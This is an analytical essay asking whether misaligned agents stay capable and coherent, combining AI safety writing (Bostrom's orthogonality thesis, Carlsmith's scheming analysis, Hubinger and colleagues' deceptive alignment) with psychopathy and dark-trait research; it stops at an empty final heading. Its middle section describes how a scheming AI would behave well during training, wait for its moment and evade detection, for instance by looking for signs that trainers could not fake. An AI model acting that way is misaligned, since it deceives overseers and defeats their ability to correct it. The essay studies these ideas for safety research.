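# Do misaligned agents stay coherent? What research on successful psychopathy and long-term deception shows

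## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

An agent is misaligned when its aims conflict with those of the people or institution it is supposed to serve. Researchers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly apply the word to software, but it applies equally to an embezzling treasurer or a double agent. They have argued for more than a decade over whether misalignment and ability interfere with each other. Some writers hold that a badly motivated agent undermines itself, so the agents with the worst motives will seldom be the most able. Others hold that an agent with harmful aims can be as able as any other.

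The answer matters most for AI systems that hide hostile aims behind good behaviour until they are strong enough to act on them. Such a system would have to stay capable and pursue its aims consistently for a long time, so it is a less likely danger if bad motives weaken those qualities. Experiments on AI models now bear directly on this question, as does older research on people. Psychologists have spent decades measuring callous and manipulative traits and checking how high scorers do on intelligence tests and at work.

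### Plato's argument and its modern relatives

The idea that wickedness undermines a person's ability to act goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC. In its first book, Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, maintains that complete injustice is stronger and more profitable than justice. He has in mind men who can bring whole cities under their control, not pickpockets. Socrates asks whether a city, an army or a band of robbers could accomplish anything together if its members wronged one another, and Thrasymachus admits that they could not. Socrates then argues that injustice breeds hatred and faction wherever it arises, even within a single person, and so leaves the unjust individual "incapable of accomplishing anything because of inner faction and lack of self-agreement".

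Villains do accomplish things. Socrates replies that those who succeed were only "half corrupted by injustice", and that they could succeed because enough justice remained among them to stop them robbing each other. This reply defends the claim but makes it very hard to test, since any wrongdoer who succeeds is then counted as not wholly unjust. A fair test needs a measure of badness that does not depend on whether the wrongdoer succeeds.

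The step from the gang to the individual is also weak. A gang of mutual cheats falls apart because its members want different things and cannot trust each other. A selfish person's interests conflict with other people's but need not conflict with one another. Thrasymachus could have raised this objection, but by this stage he is agreeing to everything to avoid offending the company. The argument still suggests two distinct ways that bad aims might harm an agent. They might make others unwilling to cooperate with it, or they might damage its own planning and resolve. The first can happen without the second, since an embezzler whom nobody trusts any more may still plan as well as before.

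The title of a 2025 essay, *Alignment is capability*, sums up a version of the claim for AI. Most tasks people give an AI system depend on what they want, so a system that misjudges this will perform worse. That is hard to dispute, but understanding what people want is different from wanting it oneself. A con artist, for example, has to understand what people want as well as a nurse does.

Writers on AI discussion forums make a more empirical argument. They point out that antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis for people with a lasting pattern of lying, stealing and other rule-breaking, is associated with lower non-verbal intelligence. They also say that dogs and cats grew cleverer as domestication made them gentler. One version of the argument holds that everyone starts out well disposed, and that trauma makes people hostile if they have less mental reserve to cope with it. Others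 on the same forums reply that many people are both clever and malicious, and that patterns among animals and humans reflect how those particular species evolved.

Even if low ability makes people bad, bad aims may not lower anyone's ability, and only that second effect would make a hostile AI less dangerous. Developers can train a system to be capable whatever its aims turn out to be. A few forum writers propose creating a link between bad aims and low ability by training models so that any malicious behaviour comes with incompetence. Sceptics expect that an attacker could get around this by asking the model to play a brilliant villain.

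### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known statement of the opposing view is *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) by Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. He argues that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. An extremely intelligent mind might therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island.

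The argument for this *orthogonality thesis* is that a search for effective plans works the same way whatever the plans are for. Bostrom also answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn what is good and be moved to act on it. David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone would defeat this objection, but Bostrom does not need Hume to be right. The agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

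Bostrom illustrates his narrow meaning of "intelligence" with an example from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this indifference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, and notes only that such a man could still plan impeccably. Defining "intelligent" to include having good values would miss the worry about AI, which concerns what a system can bring about, not whether it deserves praise.

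Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold very complicated goals. An intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and had the power to alter itself, might not stay intelligent for long. In the second case the aim does destroy ability, but it does so because the agent wants to be stupid, and neither cruelty nor greed involves that wish.

The orthogonality thesis is about what is logically possible, and Bostrom adds that it does not imply any given combination of intelligence and goals is easy to build. It could therefore still be true of possible minds even if every callous person alive scored badly on intelligence tests. Plato's strong version is much easier to refute, since one thoroughly bad and thoroughly effective person would disprove it. Data can settle a question that falls between the two, which is how often bad aims and high ability occur together in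 agents that actually arise, and whether having bad aims puts an agent at any disadvantage. The orthogonality thesis does not answer that question, so by itself it does not support predictions such as that of the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that some future AI would be ruthless by default.

### What a schemer would need

To be dangerous, a hidden enemy has to be *coherent* as well as capable. A coherent agent keeps its abilities and pursues the same aims over time. A gifted person who drops every project after a month is not coherent in this sense, and neither is a single-minded person who loses the skills a project needs. Some AI researchers expect this kind of incoherence rather than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, a view they call the "hot mess" account.

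*Scheming* is hiding misaligned aims while behaving well, in order to pursue those aims later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether AI training would produce it. In training, a model attempts many tasks while an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Carlsmith's schemer understands this process and performs well in it to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. To scheme, a model must know that it is a model in training, care about what happens after the period over which training rewards it, and judge that behaving well now will bring power later. Carlsmith gave a gut estimate of about 25% for the chance that ordinary training methods would produce scheming in a model that is somewhat better than humans, aware of its situation and coherently pursuing goals.

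Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues had described the underlying logic four years earlier in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), calling it deceptive alignment. They noticed that training can bring a system to reflect its trainers' goal in two ways. Training may change the system's own goal, or the system may keep its goal and learn what its trainers reward as a fact about the world.

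Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a robot on a three-by-three grid. Its trainers want it to reach corner A, but the robot wants to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There will be five runs, and the trainers can modify the robot only after each of the first two. If the robot goes to B in the first run, they correct it, and it goes to A in the remaining four. If it goes to A in the first two runs, nobody corrects it, and it can go to B in the last three. A robot that knows all this will therefore behave well for two runs. Hubinger and colleagues say this reasoning works only if the robot's aim extends beyond the next modification, it has some idea of what its trainers are selecting for, and it expects the threat of modification to end.

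Neither work lists its assumptions in quite this form, but between them the two accounts lean on five.

*Independence* is the assumption that harmful aims do not lower ability. It is a natural assumption if one thinks of a mind as a planning engine whose goals can be changed without affecting how well it plans. Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness and doubts that humans have it, because people's values, habits and skills are intertwined. He imagines two equally strong and clever workers on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and took the job to earn money for animal charities. Fred does not care about animals and enjoys the work for its own sake. Fred will probably do the job better, since Bob handles the animals too gently and is distracted by horror. Yet Carlsmith also mentions spies who serve well in governments they despise. The misaligned agent on the farm is Bob, the kind one,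 and he does worse because his feelings interfere with the task. A callous man with secret plans of his own might do the job just as well as if he had no such plans.

The aims also have to last, which is *persistence*. The two works point to different outcomes here, though both start from the observation that once a system behaves perfectly for strategic reasons, its real aim no longer affects what it does in training. Hubinger and colleagues infer that training will then barely change the aim, which will "crystallize", apart from random drift and some pressure towards simpler goals. Carlsmith reports an objection from the researcher Katja Grace that if any of a thousand hidden aims would produce the same good behaviour, nothing keeps the system on one of them, and it may drift from one to another. The work itself may also change the aim. In Carlsmith's example, someone might come to care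 about bricks if they spent a million years stacking them in a desert to earn money for charity, while a machine rewired their brain to stack bricks better.

*Restraint* means passing up small gains that would expose the agent. The robot on the grid shows restraint by ignoring corner B twice, but its case is easy because it knows exactly when training stops and how much it gains by waiting. Carlsmith gives harder cases. A model that cares about gold coins over the next six months has no reason to wait a year for a chance to escape. A model that wants at least one paperclip, and can make a dozen today, gains little by waiting to take control of the world. A model that wants as many paperclips as possible might wait even if its chance of taking control is remote. So restraint depends on how far into the future an agent's goals extend and how much it gives up by waiting, as well as on self-control.

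*Affordable concealment* is the assumption that hiding its aims takes so little effort that an agent can still perform well. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its ends, and keep checking whether the moment to act has come. If it sabotages anything before then, it must also hide the evidence. Carlsmith gives a toy estimate for the initial decision alone. If a model takes at most 10,000 steps of computation in sequence and the decision needs ten of them, the decision uses about 0.1% of the model's thinking. Keeping up the deception could take far more. A murderer asked about the night of the crime has to invent a story and keep it consistent, whereas an innocent person can simply remember it. Hubinger and colleagues accept that watching for opportunities takes extra computation, but say that the amount is unclear and might be small compared with what a complex task itself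 requires.

The last assumption, *escape from detection*, is that others do not detect the agent. Carlsmith compares a closely supervised AI to someone planning a coup in a surveillance state where the police keep staging false opportunities and control much of the news. A plotter who acts too early is caught, while one who waits for a perfectly safe moment does useful work for the other side, perhaps for so long that the moment never comes. Hubinger and colleagues think a sufficiently advanced system could look for signs that no trainer could fake, such as the answer to a calculation too hard for anyone to have completed during its training.

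Plato's inner faction, if it exists, would undermine the assumptions of independence and persistence. The loss of other people's trust matters more for detection and for whether several schemers could work together. The assumptions also differ in how completely they must hold. An agent with a great deal to gain can accept some loss of ability or a fair risk of exposure, but an agent whose aim has drifted away no longer has a reason to scheme.

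### Psychopathy and the other dark traits

Among the people psychologists routinely measure, those with strong psychopathic traits are the closest human counterpart to a badly motivated agent. Psychopathy is a set of traits that includes callousness, manipulation, low fear and poor impulse control. It does not involve losing touch with reality. In the 1940s, the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley gave the classic description of a psychopath as someone who is likeable on the surface but feels little remorse or attachment. *Misconceptions regarding psychopathic personality* (Berg, Smith and colleagues, 2013) concludes from the research that psychopathy is a matter of degree, with no sharp line between psychopaths and everyone else.

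They also distinguish psychopathy from antisocial personality disorder, the diagnosis in the forum argument. Clinicians diagnose the disorder mainly from conduct, especially crime, whereas psychopathy is defined mainly by personality. In prisons, the disorder is two to three times as common as psychopathy. A finding about one therefore does not carry over to the other. Because the diagnosis is based largely on rule-breaking, clinicians will also tend to miss people who break rules without anyone noticing.

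One leading model divides psychopathy into three components. *Boldness* is social confidence and calm in the face of threat. *Meanness* is callousness and a readiness to exploit people. *Disinhibition* is poor impulse control. Meanness comes closest to having aims that conflict with other people's, while disinhibition is closer to a lack of restraint, and boldness is neither. If people with high total scores turn out to be reckless, that may only be because recklessness is part of the definition. A better test of the claim about bad aims is how people do when they are mean without being disinhibited.

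Researchers measure psychopathy by interview or by questionnaire. The standard interview tool is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R. A rater interviews the person, reads the case files and scores 20 items for a total between 0 and 40, according to *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021). Most researchers call a person who scores 30 or more a psychopath. The checklist's developers built it around prisoners, so some items cover juvenile delinquency, revocation of parole and committing many types of crime. A callous person who has never been arrested cannot easily score high on those items.

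Such people are easier to reach with questionnaires, in which respondents rate statements about themselves. The best-known include the Psychopathic Personality Inventory and the Levenson scale. Berg and colleagues report that total scores agree moderately to highly with the judgements of interviewers and observers, even though the questionnaires ask habitual liars to describe themselves.

Who counts as a psychopath depends on the test used. Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 15 studies of 11,497 adults in the general population and estimated a prevalence of 4.5%, but only 1.2% with the PCL-R. Part of the gap comes from loose criteria in some studies, two of which counted students as psychopathic if they scored 3 or more on at least 8 of 16 questionnaire items. So two papers on "psychopaths" may describe quite different people, such as violent prisoners and brash undergraduates.

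*Successful psychopathy* means strong psychopathic traits plus an outcome the researcher counts as success, such as high status or no convictions. Berg and colleagues call its existence controversial, and some of the dispute arises because studies define success differently.

*Machiavellianism* is a trait marked by cynicism, willingness to manipulate and, in theory, patient planning. Researchers assess it with questionnaires in which people agree or disagree with cynical statements about human nature and how to handle others. As defined, the trait fits the schemer better than psychopathy does, because it pairs exploitation with self-control, but people who score high on it may not be patient in practice. Researchers group Machiavellianism with psychopathy and narcissism, a trait of self-importance and entitlement, and call the three the Dark Triad, or the *dark traits*.

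These traits make it more likely that a person's aims will clash with other people's, but they are not misalignment itself. A callous surgeon may still serve a hospital well, and the person who leaks the hospital's secrets may be a warm-hearted official. Studying the traits therefore tests the claim about bad aims indirectly.

### How to read a correlation

Most of the evidence about these traits consists of correlations. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two things follow a straight-line relationship. It runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means no such relationship. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs online psychology studies, gave intelligence tests and personality questionnaires to 701 people and found correlations with IQ of -0.20 for narcissism, -0.24 for sadism (enjoyment of others' pain) and -0.02 for Machiavellianism. It also found two pooled analyses of other studies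 in which dark traits had almost no link to cognitive ability.

Correlations like these are easy to misjudge. If a dark trait and performance at some task have a correlation of -0.10 and together follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), someone in the top half on the trait has about a 47% chance of performing above the median. With no correlation, the chance would be 50%.

The figure comes from a simple formula, with the angle in radians:

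chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula comes from treating performance as r times the trait plus √(1 − r²) times an independent remainder, all in standard units. On a plot of the trait against the remainder, people form a round cloud, equally dense in every direction from the centre. Those above the median on both trait and performance fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), out of a full turn of 2π. Half of all people are above the median on the trait, so dividing the wedge's share by one half gives 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. For r = -0.10, arcsin(r)/π is about -0.032, which leaves 0.468.

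| Correlation (r) | Chance that someone in the top half on the trait performs above the median |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| -0.02 | 49% |
| -0.10 | 47% |
| -0.20 | 44% |
| -0.24 | 42% |
| -0.50 | 33% |

People who score very high on the trait do slightly worse. At r = -0.10, someone two standard deviations above average on the trait (roughly the top 2%) has about a 42% chance of performing above the median. About 39% of the top 1% of performers would come from the upper half on the trait. Many able people can therefore score high on callousness even if the correlation is weakly negative. The correlation would have to be several times stronger to make them rare.

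A correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Callousness might hurt performance, poor performance might cause callousness, or a rough childhood might produce both. Selection can also distort the correlation. Executives, for example, have been selected for ability, and a sample of them leaves out people whose traits ruined their careers earlier. And a near-zero correlation with total psychopathy scores can hide opposite correlations with the components. Berg and colleagues cite research in which the interpersonal side of psychopathy (including charm and manipulation) was associated with higher IQ, while the callous and impulsive sides were associated with lower IQ.

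## Who counts as a successful psychopath, and what explains the success?

Some people with strong psychopathic traits do well in life. If callousness damages ability, something must protect these people from the damage. Psychologists have looked for what sets them apart, but disagree about who counts as successful. *Social status as one key indicator of successful psychopathy* (Persson and Lilienfeld, 2019) lists six definitions from earlier research: having no criminal conviction, being out of prison at present, refraining from serious antisocial behaviour, having high social status, having high intelligence, or being a serial killer whom the police took years to catch.

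These definitions pick out different people. If success only means being out of prison, it includes anyone who has just been released. A clean record depends on the police and the courts as well as on the person, and it means more at 60 than at 20. If intelligence counts as success, then bad motives and ability go together in successful psychopaths by definition, which leaves nothing to test. Persson and Lilienfeld recommend treating success as a matter of degree and judging it by high status, a lack of aggressive antisocial behaviour, or both.

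The choice matters a great deal in practice. Nero, Dressel and colleagues (2025), in *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting*, studied 288 American adults whose questionnaire scores for psychopathy put them in the top 5% for their gender, along with 427 lower scorers. Participants described their schooling, household income and criminal history. Grouping their answers by definition of success gives this picture:

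| Measure of success | Very high scorers | Lower scorers |
|---|---|---|
| No conviction | 68% | 83% |
| No crime reported | 14% | 58% |
| No assault reported | 58% | 94% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 30% | 24% |
| College or graduate degree | 42% | 69% |

About two thirds of the high scorers count as successful if success means having no conviction, but only one in seven does if it means having broken no law. The high scorers had much less education than the lower scorers, but their incomes did not differ reliably. They were also almost nine years younger on average, which may explain some of the gap in education.

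The high scorers seem to have been no worse than the others at avoiding conviction. Among people who admitted a crime, about 37% of the high scorers and 41% of the others had been convicted, even though the high scorers admitted to more kinds of offence. But the police had had fewer years to catch the high scorers.

Persson and Lilienfeld gave online questionnaires to 591 American adults and measured status by combining education, household income and self-placement on a ten-rung social ladder. Status had a correlation of 0.00 with total psychopathy, 0.20 with boldness, -0.04 with meanness and -0.18 with disinhibition. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone in the top half on boldness had about a 56% chance of above-median status, against 44% for someone in the top half on disinhibition. Bold people may also overrate their status a little, since boldness correlated at 0.26 with self-placement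 on the ladder but only at 0.14 with income and 0.11 with education.

### Three explanations of success

Lilienfeld, Watts and Smith compared three explanations of successful psychopathy in *Successful Psychopathy* (2015). They wrote that there was minimal rigorous evidence that psychopathic traits ever go with success. Levesque summarises the three explanations in *Is the 'successful psychopath' a myth or reality?* (2015).

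According to the *differential-severity model*, successful psychopaths just have milder traits. If so, they should score lower than unsuccessful ones on every component, and success should be rarest among the most extreme scorers. Socrates similarly suggested that effective villains are only half corrupted.

In the *moderated-expression model*, successful psychopaths have the same psychopathic traits as unsuccessful ones, but something outside psychopathy, perhaps intelligence, self-control or good parenting, keeps them out of trouble. If self-control is one such factor, the link between psychopathic traits and crime should weaken as self-control rises.

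The *differential-configuration model* treats psychopathy as a set of separate traits. In this model, successful psychopaths have more boldness and less disinhibition than unsuccessful ones. Their total scores could match those of people in prison, but their trait profiles should differ.

If only mild cases succeed, callousness itself probably hinders success. If success depends on self-control, a thoroughly callous agent that has it can be effective. And if the mix of traits matters, much of the apparent disadvantage of psychopathy comes from impulsivity.

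The moderation and configuration models are hard to tell apart because good self-control is roughly the same as low disinhibition. Researchers who define psychopathy by callousness and manipulation will see self-control as a separate trait that restrains it, while those who include disinhibition in the definition will see self-control as part of the psychopath's mix of traits. In a 2010 survey, 146 psychologists, lawyers and professors described a successful psychopath they knew, and the people described had more self-discipline than typical psychopaths. Levesque presents the survey as support for the configuration model, while Young (2020), in *"Successful" psychopaths learn to control their antisocial impulses*, presents it as an early hint that successful psychopaths learn to restrain themselves. The survey fits both models, and it relies on the impressions of acquaintances.

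### From newspaper advertisements to brain scans

Until the 1970s, most research on psychopathy concerned prisoners. In 1977 the psychologist Cathy Widom tried to find psychopaths elsewhere by advertising in Boston newspapers. *On the trail of the elusive successful psychopath* (Smith, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2014) quotes a version that asked for "charming, aggressive, carefree people who are impulsively irresponsible" but good at handling others. About 65% of the participants met criteria for sociopathy, an informal term close to psychopathy. Several were business managers or investment bankers, but many had arrest records. Smith and colleagues conclude that Widom had found troublemakers who had largely escaped the law, not high achievers. An advertisement for irresponsible people will also tend to miss callous people with good self-control.

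Ishikawa and colleagues (2001), in *Autonomic stress reactivity and executive functions in successful and unsuccessful criminal psychopaths*, compared 13 psychopathic people without convictions, 16 with convictions and 26 controls, all recruited from the community. They measured bodily reactions to an emotionally stressful situation and gave everyone the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person has to work out a rule for sorting cards and then abandon it when the tester changes it without warning. The convicted group's heart and circulation reacted less to stress than the controls' did. The unconvicted group reacted more strongly than both other groups and did better on the card test.

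Milder traits cannot easily explain the card-sorting result, because they would put the unconvicted group between the convicted group and the controls, and it did better than both. Levesque also describes a comparison of 29 psychopathic people in which those with and without convictions differed only on some parts of the standard psychopathy checklist. The stress result fits poorly with the idea that boldness explains success, since bold people should stay calm under threat and these people reacted more than average. Perhaps feeling alarm in time helps a person avoid arrest. The unconvicted group had also had more parental absence in childhood than the others, which does not suggest that good parenting protected them.

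But the groups had only 13 and 16 people. A study that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, and small studies that do find a difference tend to overestimate its size. Arrest and prison might also have impaired the convicted group's performance, rather than poor performance leading to arrest.

Gao and Raine (2010), in *Successful and Unsuccessful Psychopaths*, proposed that successful psychopaths have unusually good self-regulation, which depends on the front of the brain. Lasko, Chester and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of the relationship between psychopathy and greater gray matter density*, looked for physical signs of this. They measured grey matter density in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region that helps people control impulses and manage emotions. They scanned 80 young adults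 in relationships of at least six months and 64 undergraduates, and counted both groups as successful.

Among the 80, density correlated with psychopathy at 0.15 on the left side of the brain and 0.17 on the right after the researchers controlled for gender, but neither correlation was statistically significant. Among the undergraduates, the callous and manipulative traits of psychopathy correlated with density at 0.40 on the left and 0.27 on the right, while the impulsive traits did not correlate significantly with it. When the two samples were pooled, the correlations were 0.27 on the left and 0.22 on the right.

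This is weak evidence for the brake, because having a steady partner or a place at university is a low bar for success, and the researchers scanned no unsuccessful group for comparison. Earlier studies of prisoners had linked psychopathy to less grey matter in the left prefrontal cortex, but prisoners differ from students in drug use and trauma as well as in success. Lasko and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the extra grey matter affects behaviour.

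Lasko and Chester then studied a much larger sample in a 2021 paper, using seven years of data on 1,354 young people in Arizona and Pennsylvania who had committed serious offences. They explain in Neuroscience News' *Not all psychopaths are violent. Study reveals why some are 'successful' instead* that they chose adolescent offenders because impulse control improves at that age and reoffending is a real-world measure of failure.

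Ellwood (2021) reports in *Longitudinal study suggests greater impulse control separates 'successful' from 'unsuccessful' psychopaths* that the participants answered questions every six months about their psychopathic traits, impulse control, suppression of aggression and any new crimes. Those who began with more grandiose and manipulative traits gained impulse control faster. This link was nearly twice as strong among those who did not reoffend as among those who did, and the corresponding link for suppressing aggression was more than twice as strong. Young reports that the pattern held when Lasko and Chester changed the number of new offences that counted as failure, and when they used school enrolment as the measure of success.

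Lasko and Chester see this faster improvement as support for a *compensatory model*, in which some psychopathic people develop self-control that offsets their antisocial impulses. But they accept that even successful psychopathic people may end up with less self-control than their less psychopathic peers, despite improving faster. People who start low have more room to improve, so a low start might account for part of the steeper rise. Explaining a lack of new offences by impulse control is also somewhat circular, because committing offences on impulse is one of the main signs of lacking it.

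Other studies of young offenders have mixed results on whether self-restraint weakens the link between psychopathic traits and offending. *Influence of psychopathic traits on desistance factors from criminal behavior during transition* reports that, among 165 adolescent offenders followed for ten years, psychopathic traits declined but remained strongly linked to offending. Growing maturity, including self-restraint, did not weaken the link. By contrast, Dolan (2025), in *Psychopathic personality and weak impulse control pair up to predict teen property crime*, describes a study in which teenagers were especially likely to commit property crimes if they had both psychopathic traits and weak executive function, the mental skills of planning and holding back impulses. Researchers need many more people to show that one trait changes the effect of another than to show that either has an effect,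 so the result from 165 offenders does not rule out that self-restraint weakens the link.

### The sampling problem

Prisoners are easy to find and often have extreme psychopathic traits, but they were caught for their crimes. Prison life may also harm their thinking, so a weakness found in prisoners may not come from psychopathy. Studies of students and other volunteers avoid both problems, but few participants score high on psychopathy. Studies that recruit through businesses or employment agencies tend to be small.

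Nero and colleagues got around this by recruiting most of their high scorers through a website about psychopathy that offered a screening questionnaire. The average high scorer was above the 99th percentile. This sample has its own bias, since people who look up psychopathy and take a test for it may have had more trouble in life than callous people who never wonder about themselves. The questionnaire may also overstate how extreme they were. When the team interviewed 44 of them using a short version of the psychopathy checklist, they averaged 14.3, below the score of 18 that clinicians have used as a cut-off.

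The main experiment tested how much these people cared about others. Participants named people at different social distances, from the person closest to them (1) to a near-stranger (100). They then made imaginary choices, such as whether to keep $155 or to take $75 so that the other person would also get $75. The amount v that a person would give up falls with social distance N according to

v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

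where V₀ is a constant starting value and a larger k means that concern for others drops away faster. Higher psychopathy scores went with a larger k, and the correlation (using the logarithm of k) was 0.43. When the researchers entered boldness, meanness and disinhibition together, only meanness predicted k, which supports using it as the stand-in for misaligned aims.

Earlier studies of students had found correlations no larger than 0.19. Sampling could explain much of the difference, because a correlation shrinks when the people in a sample have similar scores and grows when researchers add extreme cases. Suppose that the underlying straight-line relationship stays the same, but the spread of trait scores falls to a fraction u of what it was. A correlation r then becomes

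r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The lower scorers' psychopathy scores varied about 0.53 times as much as the whole sample's, which would reduce the correlation of 0.43 to about 0.24. Student samples therefore probably understate how much very strong psychopathic traits matter. But 40% of this sample came from the top 5%, so its correlations will be larger than those in the general public.

### Does boldness belong to psychopathy?

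Boldness accounts for much of the success that researchers attribute to psychopaths, including some of the findings on managers and leaders, but psychologists disagree about whether it is part of psychopathy. Smith and colleagues describe the main objection, which Miller and Lynam raised in 2012 after pooling studies of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory. The inventory's measure of fearless dominance, a trait closely related to boldness, had no link to violence or antisocial behaviour. People who scored high on it also tended to be healthy in other ways, with little anxiety or distress. Such a trait does not seem to belong in a disorder. Kiehl and Lushing object on similar grounds to the whole idea of successful psychopathy, which they call an "oxymoron" because a personality disorder has to impair several areas of a person's life.

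Lilienfeld and colleagues defend treating boldness as part of psychopathy by pointing to Cleckley's original descriptions, in which psychopaths were charming, poised and free of anxiety. Smith and colleagues add that boldness helps explain why so many people find psychopaths attractive as business or romantic partners. Persson and Lilienfeld argue that psychopathy without boldness looks much like antisocial personality disorder, though they agree that boldness alone does not make anyone a psychopath. Smith and colleagues answer the objection that "successful psychopath" is an oxymoron by noting that some people with bipolar disorder achieve remarkable things in art and science.

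The other two components, disinhibition and meanness, are also disputed. Lilienfeld, Watts and colleagues (2014), in *Psychopathy Deconstructed and Reconstructed*, cite researchers who think disinhibition is only a consequence of psychopathy, or a trait that often accompanies it. They also note that Cleckley's typical psychopath was not extremely mean. They suspect the opposing camps are describing two different kinds of people.

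In Persson and Lilienfeld's sample of 591 adults, the correlation between psychopathy and status depends on whether the definition of psychopathy includes boldness. Boldness had almost no correlation with meanness (0.04) and a negative one with disinhibition (-0.20), so the three traits do not naturally go together. Leaving out boldness and adding the other two with equal weight changes the correlation between psychopathy and status from 0.00 to (−0.04 − 0.18)/√(2 + 2 × 0.58), or about -0.12, which means that higher psychopathy scores are associated with slightly lower status in the same group of people.

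In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen rejects the diagnosis altogether and argues that decades of research have failed to support the usual picture of psychopaths as a distinct and especially dangerous kind of person. This criticism matters most for studies such as Ishikawa's, which sort people into psychopaths and others, and less for correlations with meanness or disinhibition, which do not require a diagnosis.

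Those correlations can also be used to test roughly whether callousness holds back people who can control themselves. Meanness and disinhibition correlated at 0.58 among the 591 adults, so mean people were often impulsive too. With disinhibition held constant, the correlation between meanness and status comes to about 0.08, which is close to zero. By the same calculation, however, meanness correlated at about 0.16 with self-reported problems in self-direction, which includes setting and pursuing goals.

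Some adolescents are also callous without behaving badly. Eisenbarth, Demetriou and colleagues surveyed 2,023 teenagers in Cyprus twice, a year apart, for *Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates* (2016). Those who were callous but reported few conduct problems, such as stealing or bullying, remained at low risk of anxiety, depression and aggression. In earlier work by members of the same team, 8.9% of adolescents fitted this description, while 5.7% were callous and also had conduct problems. All these findings rely on what the teenagers said about themselves, so a callous teenager who stole and lied about it would have been counted in the well-behaved group.

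## Do people with dark traits score lower on tests of intelligence and self-control?

Cleckley thought the psychopath was "usually more clever than the average person", as Bate, Boduszek and colleagues (2014) recall in *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*. The forum argument assumes the opposite. Dark traits might be more common among clever people because they can exploit others and get away with it, or among less able people because they turn to manipulation when they can't succeed in other ways. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) tested both ideas in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, using a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. Across 48 samples and 10,313 people, the pooled correlations between intelligence and the three dark traits lay between -0.05 and 0.03, and none differed reliably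 from zero.

O'Boyle and colleagues left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, so their figures provide little evidence about people with severe psychopathy. Two later meta-analyses included these groups. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) drew on 143 studies of the dark traits. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) combined 94 studies of 46,784 people.

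| Trait or diagnosis | Correlation with intelligence | Number of results pooled | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.02 | 15 | Michels |
| Narcissism | 0.02 | 13 | Michels |
| Psychopathy | -0.08 | 152 | Michels |
| Psychopathy | -0.07 | 105 | Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues |
| Antisocial personality disorder | -0.13 | 14 | Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues |
| Conduct disorder (in young people) | -0.11 | 23 | Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues |

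People with more psychopathic traits do score lower on intelligence tests, but the difference is tiny. At a correlation of -0.07, people one standard deviation above average on psychopathy would score about one IQ point below average. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 43% of the most intelligent 1% of people would come from the more psychopathic half of the population. The meta-analyses share many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

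The evidence on Machiavellianism is thinner, and Michels's figure is based on only 1,901 people. O'Boyle and colleagues found a correlation with intelligence of 0.08 among students and -0.04 among other adults. Neither correlation suggests that Machiavellians are unusually good at scheming or that they lack the intelligence for it.

### How much the studies disagree

The results behind these averages vary widely. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues estimate that 83% of the variation among their 105 results for psychopathy reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Combined with the total sample of about 27,000 people, that estimate suggests the underlying correlations have a standard deviation of roughly 0.14. The correlation might therefore be about -0.3 in some groups and 0.2 in others.

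They could explain only part of this. Psychopathy correlated with intelligence at -0.19 in samples of women but only -0.03 in samples of men. This may be because many of the men were prisoners with similarly high psychopathy scores, which would shrink the correlation. For total scores, neither the participants' age nor the choice of psychopathy test made a reliable difference to the results.

Michels's result from merging the original data of seven studies, with 966 people in all, is harder to dismiss. Within most of the studies, the correlation between psychopathy and IQ was around -0.1, but in the merged data it was -0.32. Michels suggests that each study may have covered too narrow a range of psychopathy scores to show the full relationship.

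That explanation can't account for much of the gap. By the range formula given earlier, a true correlation of -0.32 would shrink to -0.1 only if the spread of scores within each study were about 30% of the overall spread. The overall standard deviation was 8.1 points on the 40-point checklist, so the standard deviation within each study would have to be about 2.4 points, which is very narrow. More likely, the groups differed in other ways. They included young offenders, women in prison and detained sex offenders, and Michels had to convert some of their scores from different tests. If people in one institution are both more psychopathic and less educated than people in another, merging the two groups produces a correlation even if neither group shows one by itself. Michels also puts more trust in the full meta-analysis.

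The merged data showed hardly any sign of a pattern that some researchers suspect, in which moderate psychopathy goes with high ability and extreme psychopathy goes with low ability. A curve explained 11.2% of the variation in IQ, barely more than the 10.4% explained by a straight line.

### Antisocial personality disorder and the forum argument

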